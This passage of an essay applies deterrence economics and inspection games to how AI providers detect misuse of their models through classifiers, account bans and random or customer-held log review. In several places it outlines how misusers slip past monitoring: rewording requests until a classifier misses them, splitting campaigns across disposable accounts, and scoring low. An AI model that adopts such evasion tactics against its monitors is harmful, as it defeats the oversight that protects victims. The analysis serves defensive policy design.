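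If the chance of investigation (p) is 20 per cent and the penalty is $50,000, an offender facing an investigator who makes no mistakes has an expected loss of $10,000. Suppose instead that the investigator wrongly clears 20 per cent of the offenders investigated (a) and wrongly penalises 10 per cent of the innocent people investigated (b). Offending then adds only $7,000 to a person's expected loss, because an offender expects to lose $8,000 and an innocent person $1,000. Raising the penalty to about $71,400 would restore the difference to $10,000, but it would also raise an innocent person's expected loss to about $1,430. Faced with that risk, a bank that uses a model to test its own defences might stop doing so or switch to another provider.

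The balance between p and f also depends on how people feel about risk. A 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 5 per cent chance of losing $10,000 both cost $500 on average. Someone who dislikes risk finds the second worse, and someone who enjoys risk finds it better. Becker mentioned a common opinion among people with judicial experience that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In Becker's model, this means that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. If so, making detection rarer and punishment proportionally heavier would increase crime.

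Impatience has a similar effect. Polinsky and Shavell note that criminals may discount the future heavily, so the later years of a long sentence do little to deter them. Severity is a stronger deterrent for people who dislike risk, but the best fine may still be well below the maximum, because a maximum fine imposes a large risk on everyone who offends anyway. Studies of tax and crime have partly tested which of these descriptions fits.

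A bank whose software depends on one account has good reason to fear even a small chance of losing it. An operator with fifty disposable accounts loses one every so often and can budget for it. The operator is therefore probably close to risk-neutral, and the threat of a rare ban probably deters it less than it deters an honest customer.

### When a ban is the only penalty

Many misusers are beyond the reach of courts. If the provider can only close the account, the penalty (f in Becker's model) shrinks to the replacement cost, meaning the money and time the misuser must spend to regain equivalent access. This might be millions of dollars for a bank, but for someone using a stolen key it is the price of another one.

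In an illustrative model, a misused account earns v a day and costs c to obtain, and the provider detects and bans it at a rate of h per day. The account lasts 1/h days on average, so its average profit is v/h − c. Misuse therefore loses money on average only when h exceeds v/c. This is Becker's condition in daily terms, with h in place of p and c in place of f.

The table gives the longest average time to detection at which misuse is unprofitable. If v is $200, the provider must catch accounts within 2.5 days on average when c is $500, but within 100 days on average when c is $20,000.

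| Replacement cost | Misuse earns $200 a day | Misuse earns $2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes |
| $500 | 2.5 days | 6 hours |
| $20,000 | 100 days | 10 days |

If misuse takes 100 days to become profitable, a provider could search several successive 30-day records before then. If it takes 2.5 days, the length of the retention window hardly matters, and the outcome depends mainly on how fast the software searches the records. Detection after the deadline still reduces the misuser's profit. If detection takes ten days on average and a new account costs $500, the misuser pays the equivalent of $50 a day for accounts and keeps $150 a day.

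Strictly, v should be what the misuser earns beyond their next best option. If a freely downloadable model would earn them $150 a day, the provider's model adds only $50, and the provider can drive them away by catching accounts within ten days. But driving them away achieves less than stopping their misuse altogether, because they carry on with the other model.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies the same weakness in online communities, where people could shed a bad reputation by registering again. In its model, strangers repeatedly meet in pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If nobody can change names, members can keep almost everyone honest by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, cheats return as newcomers. Members then have to treat all newcomers badly for a while, which the paper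 calls making them "pay their dues". It proves that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement does much better.

A provider can demand dues by setting low usage limits for new accounts, checking identities or withholding its strongest models until an account has a good record. Each of these raises c for honest newcomers as well as returning misusers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that monitoring a user over time requires a stable identity, and suggests that providers may want to make disposable identities harder to obtain, for example by verifying identity or payment.

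An entry fee is simpler, but it tends to keep out the wrong people. Friedman and Resnick imagine a community in which a fee burdens poor members a hundred times more than wealthy ones. A fee large enough to stop the wealthy from cheating would shut out the poor. Students are likely to be among the poor members, and successful fraudsters among the wealthy.

They prefer a pseudonym that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks the person's identity, then uses cryptography to certify the pseudonym without seeing it. If the user cheats, the bad reputation stays with them, even though the people running the community don't know their name. This might suit a provider that wants to know little about its customers. It would not stop the thief, who uses the bank's identity and would switch to another company's after a ban.

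### How detection accumulates over many requests

Many kinds of misuse take hundreds of requests, and each one gives the provider another chance to catch the misuse. If the provider catches each bad request with probability q, independently of the others, it misses all n of them with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^n, a formula that Stigler applied to repeat offenders. A classifier that catches only one bad request in a thousand has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one over 1,000 such requests.

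This makes bulk misuse easier to deter. A misuser who earns $200 a day and pays $500 for a new account recovers that cost in 2.5 days. If q is 0.1 per cent, the provider catches them within that time on average only if they send more than 400 requests a day. Anyone who can earn the same money with fewer requests stays in profit.

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to competitors who train their own models on large numbers of answers from another company's model. It assumes that the chance of detection rises with the amount of text taken, and finds that penalties can be very effective if detection is reliable. Penalties are also more credible here than against a thief, because a competitor is usually an identifiable company with assets. The paper warns that penalties could also suppress legitimate, small-scale distillation.

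The 63 per cent chance of detection holds only if misses are independent, and they often won't be. A classifier usually misses a request for a reason, such as a language it handles badly or a convincing cover story, and the same reason may apply to the misuser's next request. Suppose a classifier catches no requests from 90 per cent of misusers and 1 per cent of requests from the other 10 per cent. It still catches 0.1 per cent of bad requests on average. But if each misuser sends 1,000 requests, it will almost certainly detect those in the second group and never detect those in the first, so the overall chance of detection falls to 10 per cent. Misusers can lower it further by trying different wordings until one gets through and then reusing it.

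A provider can partly break this pattern by retraining its classifier or adding another that works differently. It can also inspect some requests at random, which at least keeps the classifier's blind spots from determining what a reviewer sees.

A misuser can also weaken the penalty by splitting a campaign across accounts. If the misuser spreads the 1,000 requests evenly over ten accounts and the misses are independent, the provider still has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. But each ban removes only a tenth of the misuser's access, unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong together.

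### Deterring, interrupting and blocking

A provider that fails to deter misuse can still limit it by interrupting or blocking it. Deterrence stops a misuser from starting, because the expected loss is greater than the gain. The provider interrupts misuse when it notices a campaign under way and cuts off access. It blocks misuse when the model refuses a request or a classifier stops the answer.

ZDR leaves blocking mostly intact but does more to weaken interruption, along with any deterrence the threat of interruption would have provided. Better blocking can make up for part of this by lowering v, because a misuser whose requests often fail earns less per day.

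State-backed groups are probably the hardest misusers to deter. Their members draw salaries, their government is unlikely to hand them over for trial, and their budgets can cover almost any replacement cost. In the earlier example's terms, v is so much larger than c that no realistic rate of detection would deter them.

Banning such a group's accounts can still be worthwhile because of the harm the group would otherwise go on to do. Polinsky and Shavell call this purpose of punishment incapacitation, which means removing someone from a position where they can cause harm, as when a court takes away a driver's licence. A lower chance of detection calls for a heavier penalty when the aim is deterrence. The right penalty for incapacitation does not depend on that chance, so a provider should ban such a group even if it rarely finds one.

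How much harm a ban prevents depends on how quickly the group comes back. Suppose the provider takes ten days on average to find an account and the group takes five days to replace it. The group then has access two thirds of the time. If the provider finds accounts in two days instead, the group has access 29 per cent of the time. If the group can replace an account within an hour, it has access more than 97 per cent of the time, whether the provider takes two days or ten.

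This calculation treats every day of access as equally useful. A group that got the one answer it needed on the first day loses nothing when the provider bans it on the tenth, and only blocking that answer would have stopped it.

### What misusers believe about detection

Unlike blocking and interruption, deterrence works only through misusers' beliefs, and the calculations above assume that misusers know p or h. Polinsky and Shavell point out that behaviour depends on the probability people perceive, and that people may take some time to notice that enforcement has improved.

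Heavy penalties magnify the effect of wrong beliefs about the chance of being penalized. Bebchuk and Kaplow derived this result, and Sanchirico cites it among the qualifications to Becker. If the true chance of detection is 2 per cent and the misuser believes it is 0.5 per cent, a $100,000 penalty deters as much as a $500 loss when it should deter as much as a $2,000 loss. Doubling the penalty increases the shortfall from $1,500 to $3,000. The effect of overestimates grows in the same way, so a heavier penalty could also frighten off more of the honest customers who overrate the chance of a false accusation.

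Misusers have little evidence of their risk of being caught besides what happens to their own accounts. Suppose one of them thinks it equally likely that the monitor catches 1 per cent of requests like theirs and that it catches none. After 300 requests without a ban, they should see about a 5 per cent chance that it catches 1 per cent. A provider could make the absence of a ban less reassuring by waiting a random number of days before closing a detected account, but the misuse would continue in the meantime.

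## Theory: random and targeted review

The chance of detection is fixed in Becker's condition, but in reality the provider chooses it. How much review is worth paying for depends on how much misuse there is to find, which in turn depends on how much the provider reviews. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

### The inspection game

Suppose a user gains b = $10 by misusing a model if the provider doesn't review the traffic. If the provider does review it, the user forfeits the gain and loses F = $90. (Becker's offender keeps the gain even when caught, so the equivalent penalty in his condition is $100.) A review costs the provider k = $1. A review that finds misuse averts d = $50 of harm, which the provider counts as its own loss.

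| | Provider reviews | Provider does not review |
|---|---|---|
| User misuses the model | User −$90, provider −$1 | User +$10, provider −$50 |
| User behaves | User $0, provider −$1 | User $0, provider $0 |

The only stable outcome is a mixture, in which the provider and the customer each act unpredictably and neither can gain by changing strategy. If the provider always reviewed, nobody would misuse the model and the reviews would waste money. But once it stopped reviewing, misuse would become worthwhile again.

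If the provider reviews a share p of users, a user who misuses the model gains 10(1 − p) − 90p dollars on average. This is zero when p is 10 per cent or, in general, b/(b + F), where b is the gain from misuse that isn't reviewed ($10) and F is the loss when it is ($90). If a share v of users misuse the model, a review saves $50v on average and costs $1. The provider therefore breaks even when v is 2 per cent or, in general, k/d, where k is the cost of a review and d is the amount saved by reviewing a user who misuses the model.

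The penalty, F, appears only in the formula for the review rate. If F doubles to $180, the review rate falls to 5.3 per cent and the misuse rate stays at 2 per cent. A heavier penalty would at first deter some users, but reviewers would then find less misuse, and the provider would review less until misuse returned to 2 per cent. Tsebelis (1990) reached the same conclusion about criminals and the police, finding that under a wide range of conditions a more severe penalty does not affect crime at equilibrium.

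So in this model a heavier penalty improves privacy but does not deter more misuse. The provider reviews about half as many innocent users as before, while the share of users whose misuse escapes review rises slightly, from 1.8 to 1.9 per cent.

Misuse falls only if the provider's incentives change. Cheaper reviews would reduce it. A promise of confidentiality makes reviews more expensive, because the provider must then ask permission to look or risk losing the customer's goodwill. If that raises k from $1 to $5, misuse rises to 10 per cent. Misuse also rises when the provider bears less of the harm. The victims of a scam are usually strangers to the company whose model wrote it, and with k at $1, a provider that bore only a tenth of the $50 harm would tolerate misuse by 20 per cent of users.

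The result depends on who receives the penalty. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) analysed ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. There the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so a higher fine does reduce dodging. Unlike the operator, an AI provider that closes an account collects nothing and loses a customer.

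People in a laboratory experiment only partly behaved as the theory predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play a version of the game in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. A theft brought 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. The theory predicts that the heavier penalty would cut inspection from 83 to 20 per cent and leave theft at 50 per cent. Inspection fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to players reasoning less thoroughly about their opponents than the theory assumes.

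Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, reach a similar conclusion by simulation. In their model, citizens and inspectors copy more successful peers, and chance can eliminate a strategy from a small population. Very heavy penalties then tend to eliminate crime. But when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, as is most like a provider's case, neither the penalty nor the gain from crime affects the outcome. The paradox is probably too strong as a forecast, but a provider does face pressure to review less once penalties have made misuse rare.

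### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

That pressure disappears if the provider can commit to a strategy in advance. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this leadership. The inspector announces its binding strategy first, and the other side then responds. If users believe that the provider will review 11 per cent of them whatever it finds, misuse loses them $1 on average, so they stop.

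Commitment also lowers the provider's average cost per user from $1, counting both reviews and unprevented harm, to 11 cents, all of it for reviews. It makes heavier penalties useful again, because with F at $180 any review rate above 5.3 per cent is enough to deter misuse.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proved that the inspector does not even need a higher rate than in the game without commitment. At exactly 10 per cent the user is indifferent, but if the user misbehaved, the inspector could announce a rate a hair above 10 per cent and put a stop to it. The only outcome consistent with both sides' best choices is that the user behaves.

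Once everybody complies, every review costs $1 and finds nothing, so a manager looking for savings will be tempted to stop reviewing. Users who expect that to happen will not be deterred in the first place. False accusations add to the temptation. In Avenhaus's model of arms-control inspections, a false alarm hurts both the inspector and the inspected state, so an inspector who trusts the state would prefer not to inspect. Complete compliance is then possible only if the inspector commits to inspecting through a credible announcement. A provider that risks losing a bank as a customer over a false accusation has the same reason to avoid reviewing.

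Committing to a fixed number of reviews deters misuse much less than committing to a rate. In von Stengel's model, the inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer period, and the inspectee sees each one happen. Suppose there is one inspection in 30 days, and the misuser wants to offend once and would lose nine times the gain if the inspection fell on that day. The misuser waits for the inspection and offends afterwards. By von Stengel's formula, this strategy yields about 74 per cent of what the misuser would gain with no inspector. A provider would have this problem if it drew a few accounts for review each month and told their owners. It could avoid the problem by making a new random draw for every request.

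### Making a stated rate believable

Outsiders usually see only how many offenders an inspector catches, and that number can be the same whether many people offend or few. Suppose the penalty for an offence is $1,000, and 1,000 people could gain amounts from it spread evenly between nothing and $1,000. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, everyone who would gain more than $200 offends, so there are 800 offenders and the inspector catches 160. If the chance is 80 per cent, only 200 people offend, and the inspector again catches 160.

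*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) studies an authority that can reward an inspector only for the number of detections. When two levels of effort produce the same number of detections, the inspector chooses the lower level, so no payment scheme can induce the higher one. Raising the penalty can even reduce deterrence, because it shrinks the range of effort that the authority can induce. An inspector who cares strongly about reducing crime chooses the higher level instead, so the authority can induce only the strict levels. A provider's safety staff may well care this much about reducing misuse, but a customer or regulator can't tell whether they do from a report that the provider banned 160 accounts.

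A provider also cannot convince customers that it monitors closely by threatening heavier penalties. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) tested this in *Opening the Black Box* with 675 people in groups of three. One member could take money meant for the German Red Cross, knowing the penalty but not the chance of detection. When a participant had deliberately chosen the penalty, heavier penalties did go with closer monitoring, but the potential takers did not infer this. About a third expected more monitoring with a heavier penalty, another third expected less, and the average belief hardly changed. Heavier penalties still reduced taking, but because of the penalty itself, not because people thought detection was more likely.

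A provider would therefore have to state its review rate and give people a reason to believe it. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" with a verifiable probability. In a software version, the provider could choose a secret key, publish a digital fingerprint of it, and use the key and each request's serial number to decide which requests to review. At the end of the month, it would give the key to an auditor, who would check it against the fingerprint and recalculate which requests the provider should have selected. The auditor would need the serial numbers and review records but not the customers' text.

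A cruder check is to keep the records in storage the customer holds, so that the customer can count them as they arrive. But a front company could then also see which of its requests the provider sampled, and abandon a campaign as soon as an incriminating one appears. A provider could prevent this by also storing encrypted dummy records that the customer cannot distinguish from real ones.

A provider could prove that it selected a request for review even if nobody examined the request properly. An auditor could test the reviews by planting misuse. If the provider claims to review 11 per cent of requests and the auditor sends 1,000 forbidden ones from ordinary-looking accounts, about 110 should provoke a response, or more if classifiers also catch some. A much lower number would mean that the reviews are not happening or that reviewers are failing to spot the misuse.

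Automation reduces the need for providers to promise reviews. Once a provider has built software that examines the sample, each further examination costs very little, so skipping one saves little. Providers are still tempted to skip human review, because reviewers draw salaries and customers object to them more than to software.

### Choosing whom to check

So far the provider has picked users to review at random. Economists who study audits have mostly asked how to improve on random selection, and their results depend on how hard it is for an offender to look innocent.

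Townsend's 1979 analysis of lending concerns a borrower whose earnings the lender can verify only at a cost. If the lender must decide in advance exactly which reports to check, the cheapest arrangement resembles ordinary debt, where the lender inspects only borrowers who claim they can't repay in full. Appeals in OpenAI's customer-held system already resemble this, since a customer keeps its text private unless it disputes an alarm, when it may have to reveal the text.

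*Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) compares random audits with a cutoff, where the tax authority audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and nobody who reports more. The cutoff never does worse than random audits and can do better. With lump-sum taxes and fines, the cutoff is the cheapest policy that makes people report honestly.

Reviewing only what a classifier flags works like the tax cutoff only when it is hard for misusers to look innocent. A taxpayer who escapes an audit by reporting a higher income has to pay tax on that income, but a misuser may escape a classifier with little effort by rewording a request. Monitoring across requests can make this harder. Under random review, rewording a request doesn't change its chance of being selected.

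Mookherjee and Png showed in 1989 that, in very general circumstances, the best policy is to audit some reports at random and reward the people whose reports prove truthful. An AI provider could similarly credit a customer's bill when it reviews their traffic and finds no misuse. The credit would partly compensate for the intrusion and would cost little if reviews were rare.

When reviewers have time for only a few cases, a provider can combine random and targeted review. In Brzustowski and Erlanson's *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (2024), an authority divides a good among people who all want as much as possible, and it can verify only some of their claims. Its best scheme includes random audits of people whose claims exceed a cutoff. A provider might likewise randomly review customers who request the highest usage limits or the models most capable at hacking, though this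 would miss a thief who uses a stolen key at a modest rate.

#### Closer checks after a violation

A provider can also use an account's past behaviour to decide how closely to review it. In 1988, Harrington proposed a scheme to explain why many firms obey regulations that inspectors seldom enforce. The regulator sorts firms into two groups, one with rare inspections and light fines and the other with frequent inspections and heavier fines. A firm caught breaking the rules moves into the stricter group and can return through good behaviour. Firms in the first group therefore risk more inspections and heavier fines later, as well as a small fine now.

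Targeting can greatly reduce the number of reviews needed. If 5 per cent of accounts have a bad record, and a provider reviews 20 per cent of their traffic and 1 per cent of everyone else's, it reviews just under 2 per cent of traffic overall. Even under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider could sort accounts by their past classifier scores.

Two later findings weaken the case for Harrington's scheme. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested it in a laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result, which assumes identical firms with known compliance costs, may fail when each firm's costs are private. Misusers' gains likewise vary widely, and a provider rarely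 knows them. A more basic problem is that a misuser with a cheap replacement account never has to stay in the stricter group. The scheme suits established customers such as the bank, which can't easily start again under another name.

#### Whether to say where the checks fall

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asked whether schools should announce what an exam will cover, by analogy with police trying to deter speeding. His answer depends on how much effort learning and monitoring take. If learning takes students a lot of effort, announcing the exact requirements is better, because the possibility of being tested on anything in the syllabus would be too weak an incentive to make them study any of it.

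In the earlier example, misuse stops paying when the review rate passes 10 per cent. Suppose the provider's traffic falls into ten subject areas of equal size, and it can review only 6 per cent of the total. If it spreads the reviews evenly and secretly, misuse still earns $4 on average in every area and nobody stops. If it announces a 12 per cent rate in five areas and none in the others, it deters misuse in those five. If it could review 12 per cent of all traffic, it would do better to spread the reviews evenly and deter misuse in all ten.

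Concentrating review on some areas works only if misusers cannot move to the unwatched ones. Someone who wants to make a pathogen cannot switch to writing scam letters, so a provider loses little by announcing that it watches biology closely. But if it announced which hours or products it watched, misusers would use the others.

### How large a sample has to be

Random review of single requests works well against bulk misuse and badly against misuse that takes only a few requests. The table uses the earlier formula for repeated requests, with the share of requests reviewed in place of the classifier's detection rate. It assumes that reviewers recognise any misuse they see.

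| Share of requests reviewed | 10 bad requests | 100 bad requests | 1,000 bad requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Share needed for a 95% chance | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |

Few customers with confidential data would accept a 26 per cent sample. But deterrence can require much less than near-certain detection. If a whole campaign earns $10 and detection would cost the misuser $90, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough. The provider then needs to review about one request in 95 for a campaign of ten requests, or about one in 9,500 for a campaign of 1,000. These rates assume that the review comes soon enough to deprive the misuser of the gain, and that the misuser has $90 to lose.

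The provider could instead review every request from 1 per cent of accounts. If accounts are of similar size, this takes as much reading as reviewing a random 1 per cent of all requests, but it catches a misuser with a single account only 1 per cent of the time, however many bad requests they send. Sampling requests is 63 times as likely to catch a misuser who sends 100 bad requests.

Reading whole accounts is better when the requests are suspicious only in combination. If a reviewer had to see at least 20 of a campaign's 200 requests to understand it, a 1 per cent sample of requests would practically never contain enough of them. A 1 per cent sample of accounts would still have a 1 per cent chance of including the campaign's account. If the provider draws a new sample of accounts every month, the chance that it reads a given account at least once in a year rises to 11 per cent.

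A two-stage review combines some of the advantages. The provider samples single requests and, if one looks odd, opens the rest of that account's recent traffic. The second stage works only if that traffic is still stored somewhere. Under ordinary ZDR, the provider could store a random sample as requests came in, but the account's other requests would already be deleted by the time a reviewer became suspicious.

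### What each detection costs in privacy

The number of innocent conversations someone reads for each misuser found is a rough measure of how much a scheme intrudes on privacy. Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts, each with 1,000 conversations a month. Ten accounts belong to misusers, and each of these has 100 bad conversations a month. A classifier flags 2,000 conversations, of which 200 are bad and come from four of the misusers. These numbers are invented, so the comparison between schemes matters more than the totals.

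| Scheme | Conversations read | Misusers found, on average | Innocent conversations read per misuser found | Accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 0.1% of conversations | 10,000 | 0.95 | 10,500 | About 6,300 |
| Random 1% of conversations | 100,000 | 6.3 | 15,800 | Nearly all 10,000 |
| All conversations of 1% of accounts | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Only what the classifier flags | 2,000 | 4 | 450 | At most about 1,800 |

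Targeted review is by far the cheapest. Even if only 1 per cent of flagged conversations were bad, so that reviewers had to read 20,000 to find the same 200, the price would be 4,950, about half that of the smaller random sample. The larger random sample costs more per misuser than the smaller one because reviewers more often find people they have already caught.

Customers may find one method of review more intrusive than another even if both expose the same number of conversations. A 1 per cent sample exposes about ten conversations from every customer, while account review exposes everything from a hundred customers and nothing from the other 9,900. A law firm might prefer account review if it could be sure it would not be selected, because even one privileged document in a random sample could be too many. Storage also creates a privacy risk. A provider needs to keep only 10,000 conversations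 a month to take a 0.1 per cent sample, whereas keeping everything for 30 days puts all ten million at risk of a leak, even if staff read very few.

The number of reviews of innocent users per misuser found is a poor measure of deterrence. If the 0.1 per cent sample deterred nine of the ten misusers, the number of innocent conversations reviewed to find the remaining one would rise from 10,500 to about 105,000, and the scheme would look ten times as wasteful because it had deterred misuse. In the inspection game without commitment, the provider reviews 49 innocent users for each misuser it finds. With commitment, it finds no misusers, so the ratio is infinite. A provider that had to justify its reviews by the number of misusers they found would be under pressure to abandon the best policy.

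### Measuring what classifiers miss

Despite those prices, a provider with a good classifier still has a reason to review some conversations at random. If it reviews only flagged conversations, it can estimate how often the classifier's flags are wrong but not how much misuse the classifier misses, because nobody has looked at the rest.

A random sample of unflagged traffic can include misuse that nobody anticipated, and because the provider knows the odds of selection, it can estimate the total misuse in that traffic. Other evidence covers only part of what classifiers miss. Planted tests measure how often a classifier misses the kinds of misuse that the testers thought of, and complaints from victims reveal harm that somebody noticed and traced to a model.

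Suppose the classifier has found its 200 bad conversations and reviewers read 10,000 of the roughly ten million that it did not flag. If they find one bad conversation, the best estimate is that the classifier missed about 1,000 and caught one in six. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 25 to 5,600, so the classifier might be catching almost 90 per cent of misuse or only 3 per cent. Even if the reviewers find none, the classifier could still have missed about 3,000.

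Reviewers can find more misuse by looking harder where it is more likely. Avenhaus notes that when inspectors divide their work into categories, they should put more effort where violators gain most from illegal acts, and can expect to find more of those acts there. Suppose the provider spends 9,000 of its 10,000 reviews on the 100,000 unflagged conversations with the highest classifier scores, and 800 of the 1,000 missed conversations are among them. The reviewers would find about 72, enough for a useful estimate of the misuse in that group. The other 1,000 reviews would have to cover 9.9 million low-scoring conversations, and even if they found nothing, there could still be almost 30,000 bad ones. Misusers who have learned to score low would be in this low-scoring group.

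Random review also deters some misusers whom a classifier never detects. In the earlier example of correlated misses, each misuser sent 1,000 requests. Adding a random review of 0.1 per cent of requests would raise the overall chance of detection from 10 to about 67 per cent, if reviewers recognised what the classifier had missed.

They often would not if the misuse consisted of requests that each look harmless. A provider can estimate how many of those campaigns its monitoring misses only by reading some whole accounts, which is the most intrusive scheme in the table. If ten of 10,000 accounts belonged to misusers, a random sample of 100 accounts would include none of the ten about 90 per cent of the time.

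## Leaving review to the customer: theory and a field experiment

If the provider's staff may not read the bank's records, the bank's staff have to review them. In the customer-held designs, the provider's software sends an alert and the customer's staff look up the conversations behind it. For a regulated firm, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". The provider therefore relies on reviewers it doesn't employ, and it can't check their work by reading the same text. How well this review works depends largely on what the customer stands to gain or lose from finding misuse.

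### The customer as gatekeeper

In 1986 the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman analysed the liability of "gatekeepers", people who can stop someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who won't sign false accounts. Making gatekeepers liable can help when the law can't deter the wrongdoers themselves, as with a thief abroad who has no assets within reach. But Kraakman thought liability was unnecessary if gatekeepers would act anyway, and that it would fail if they couldn't detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost or if wrongdoers could find a more obliging gatekeeper.

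A bank whose key has been stolen hardly needs the threat of liability, because it already wants to stop the thief. It mainly lacks information, which the alert provides. The danger is that the bank neglects the alert, perhaps because the last forty were false or nobody watches the queue at weekends, and the thief can keep using the key.

Many companies are also prepared for a rogue employee. Anthropic found that its enterprise customers had long monitored their staff for insider risk and wanted help extending that monitoring to AI agents. Few people at a company would protect a junior programmer who runs a fraud on the side. An alert is less useful if the employee runs the team that receives it, or brings in so much money that managers would rather not know. And if the employee is breaking into a competitor's network for the company's benefit, the company may not want to stop it.

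Paying end users are harder for a customer to police. Suppose a company sells a chat assistant for $30 a month, and investigating an alert costs $50 in staff time. If the company considers only this month's revenue, it loses money by investigating, and it loses a subscriber if the alert is right. A scammer it expels can subscribe to a competitor's assistant, so the strict company loses revenue to the lax one. A bank would probably investigate anyway to protect its reputation, but a small company reselling cheap access might not.

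A front company is both the gatekeeper and the wrongdoer, so an alert sent only to it warns the offender. The same is true of an operator who owns many false accounts. If the operator instead hides among the end users of ten products, ten customers may each receive a minor alert. None has much reason to search for the other nine, or permission to compare its users' conversations with theirs.

### When a customer reports what it finds

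A customer that finds misuse could stop it and tell nobody. The provider would still want to know, because a thief who can no longer use the bank's key may already be using another company's. If told, the provider could look for the same methods there.

Suppose a customer that keeps quiet has a chance r of being found out, and then suffers a penalty F. If it reports the misuse, it suffers a smaller penalty s and spends e on lawyers, staff time and explanations. Silence costs rF on average and reporting costs s + e, so a risk-neutral customer reports when

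rF − s > e.

The left side is the expected penalty that reporting avoids, and the right side is what reporting costs. If F is $200,000, r is 10 per cent and e is $10,000, silence costs $20,000 on average, and the customer reports as long as s is below $10,000. If r falls below 5 per cent, even a complete amnesty won't persuade the customer to report.

Leniency of this kind does not have to encourage offending. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that an enforcer can charge people who report themselves slightly less than silent offenders pay on average. Offending remains about as unattractive as before, and the enforcer saves the effort of finding those who come forward. In the example, s would be just under $10,000. An amnesty would be too generous to a guilty customer, because it would cut the average cost of offending from $20,000 to $10,000. It does less harm when the customer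 is a bank that has lost a key, though it might make the bank a little more careless with the next one.

The value of r depends on what the provider learns independently. Because OpenAI sees each alert's category and severity, r should be high for any pattern its software finds. If Anthropic receives no copy of the cross-request flags, r is roughly the chance that a victim, the police or a per-request classifier exposes the misuse. If that chance were 1 per cent, staying silent would cost the customer $2,000 on average, and the provider would have to pay the customer more than $8,000 to make reporting worthwhile.

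### Reasons not to look

A customer can report only the misuse it knows about, and penalties can make it prefer not to find out. Jennifer Arlen and Kraakman examined this problem in 1997. If a company is liable for its employees' offences however careful it has been, it has a reason to prevent them. But investigating produces evidence that the authorities can use against it, so a company that expects the full penalty for whatever it uncovers may do better to investigate less. Arlen and Kraakman favoured mixed rules, under which the company remains liable but pays less if it monitored, investigated and reported.

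Suppose an alert about an end user has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and the customer gains nothing by stopping the misuse. If the customer ignores the alert, the provider has a 10 per cent chance of discovering any real misuse and imposing the $200,000 penalty, so the average cost to the customer is $2,000. Investigating takes $500 of staff time and leaves notes and messages that raise the chance of discovery to 20 per cent. If the customer investigates and then keeps quiet, its average cost is $4,500. If it reports any misuse it finds and still has to pay the full penalty, its average cost is over $20,000, so it ignores the alert.

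If the provider waives the penalty for customers that investigate, stop any misuse and report it, investigating an alert costs a customer $500 plus a 10 per cent chance of the $10,000 reporting expense. That comes to $1,500 on average, less than the $2,000 for ignoring the alert. A reduced penalty would also work if it were below $5,000. A customer that already knew about the misuse would report it with any penalty below $10,000, so the provider must be more lenient to get customers to investigate than to get them to report misuse they already know about.

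### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

These models assume that people respond to incentives as the theory predicts. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how reviewers behave when the companies they review choose and pay them.

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires an audit firm, which visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends its report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

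The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably inventing readings. The regulator hardly looked at the reports because it didn't believe them.

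The experiment covered all 473 factories that were due for such audits in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 of them continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The other 233 worked under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
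- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

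The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the factories that still chose their own auditors, to check how honest those audits were. These auditors had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so that they would comply but not seem implausibly low.

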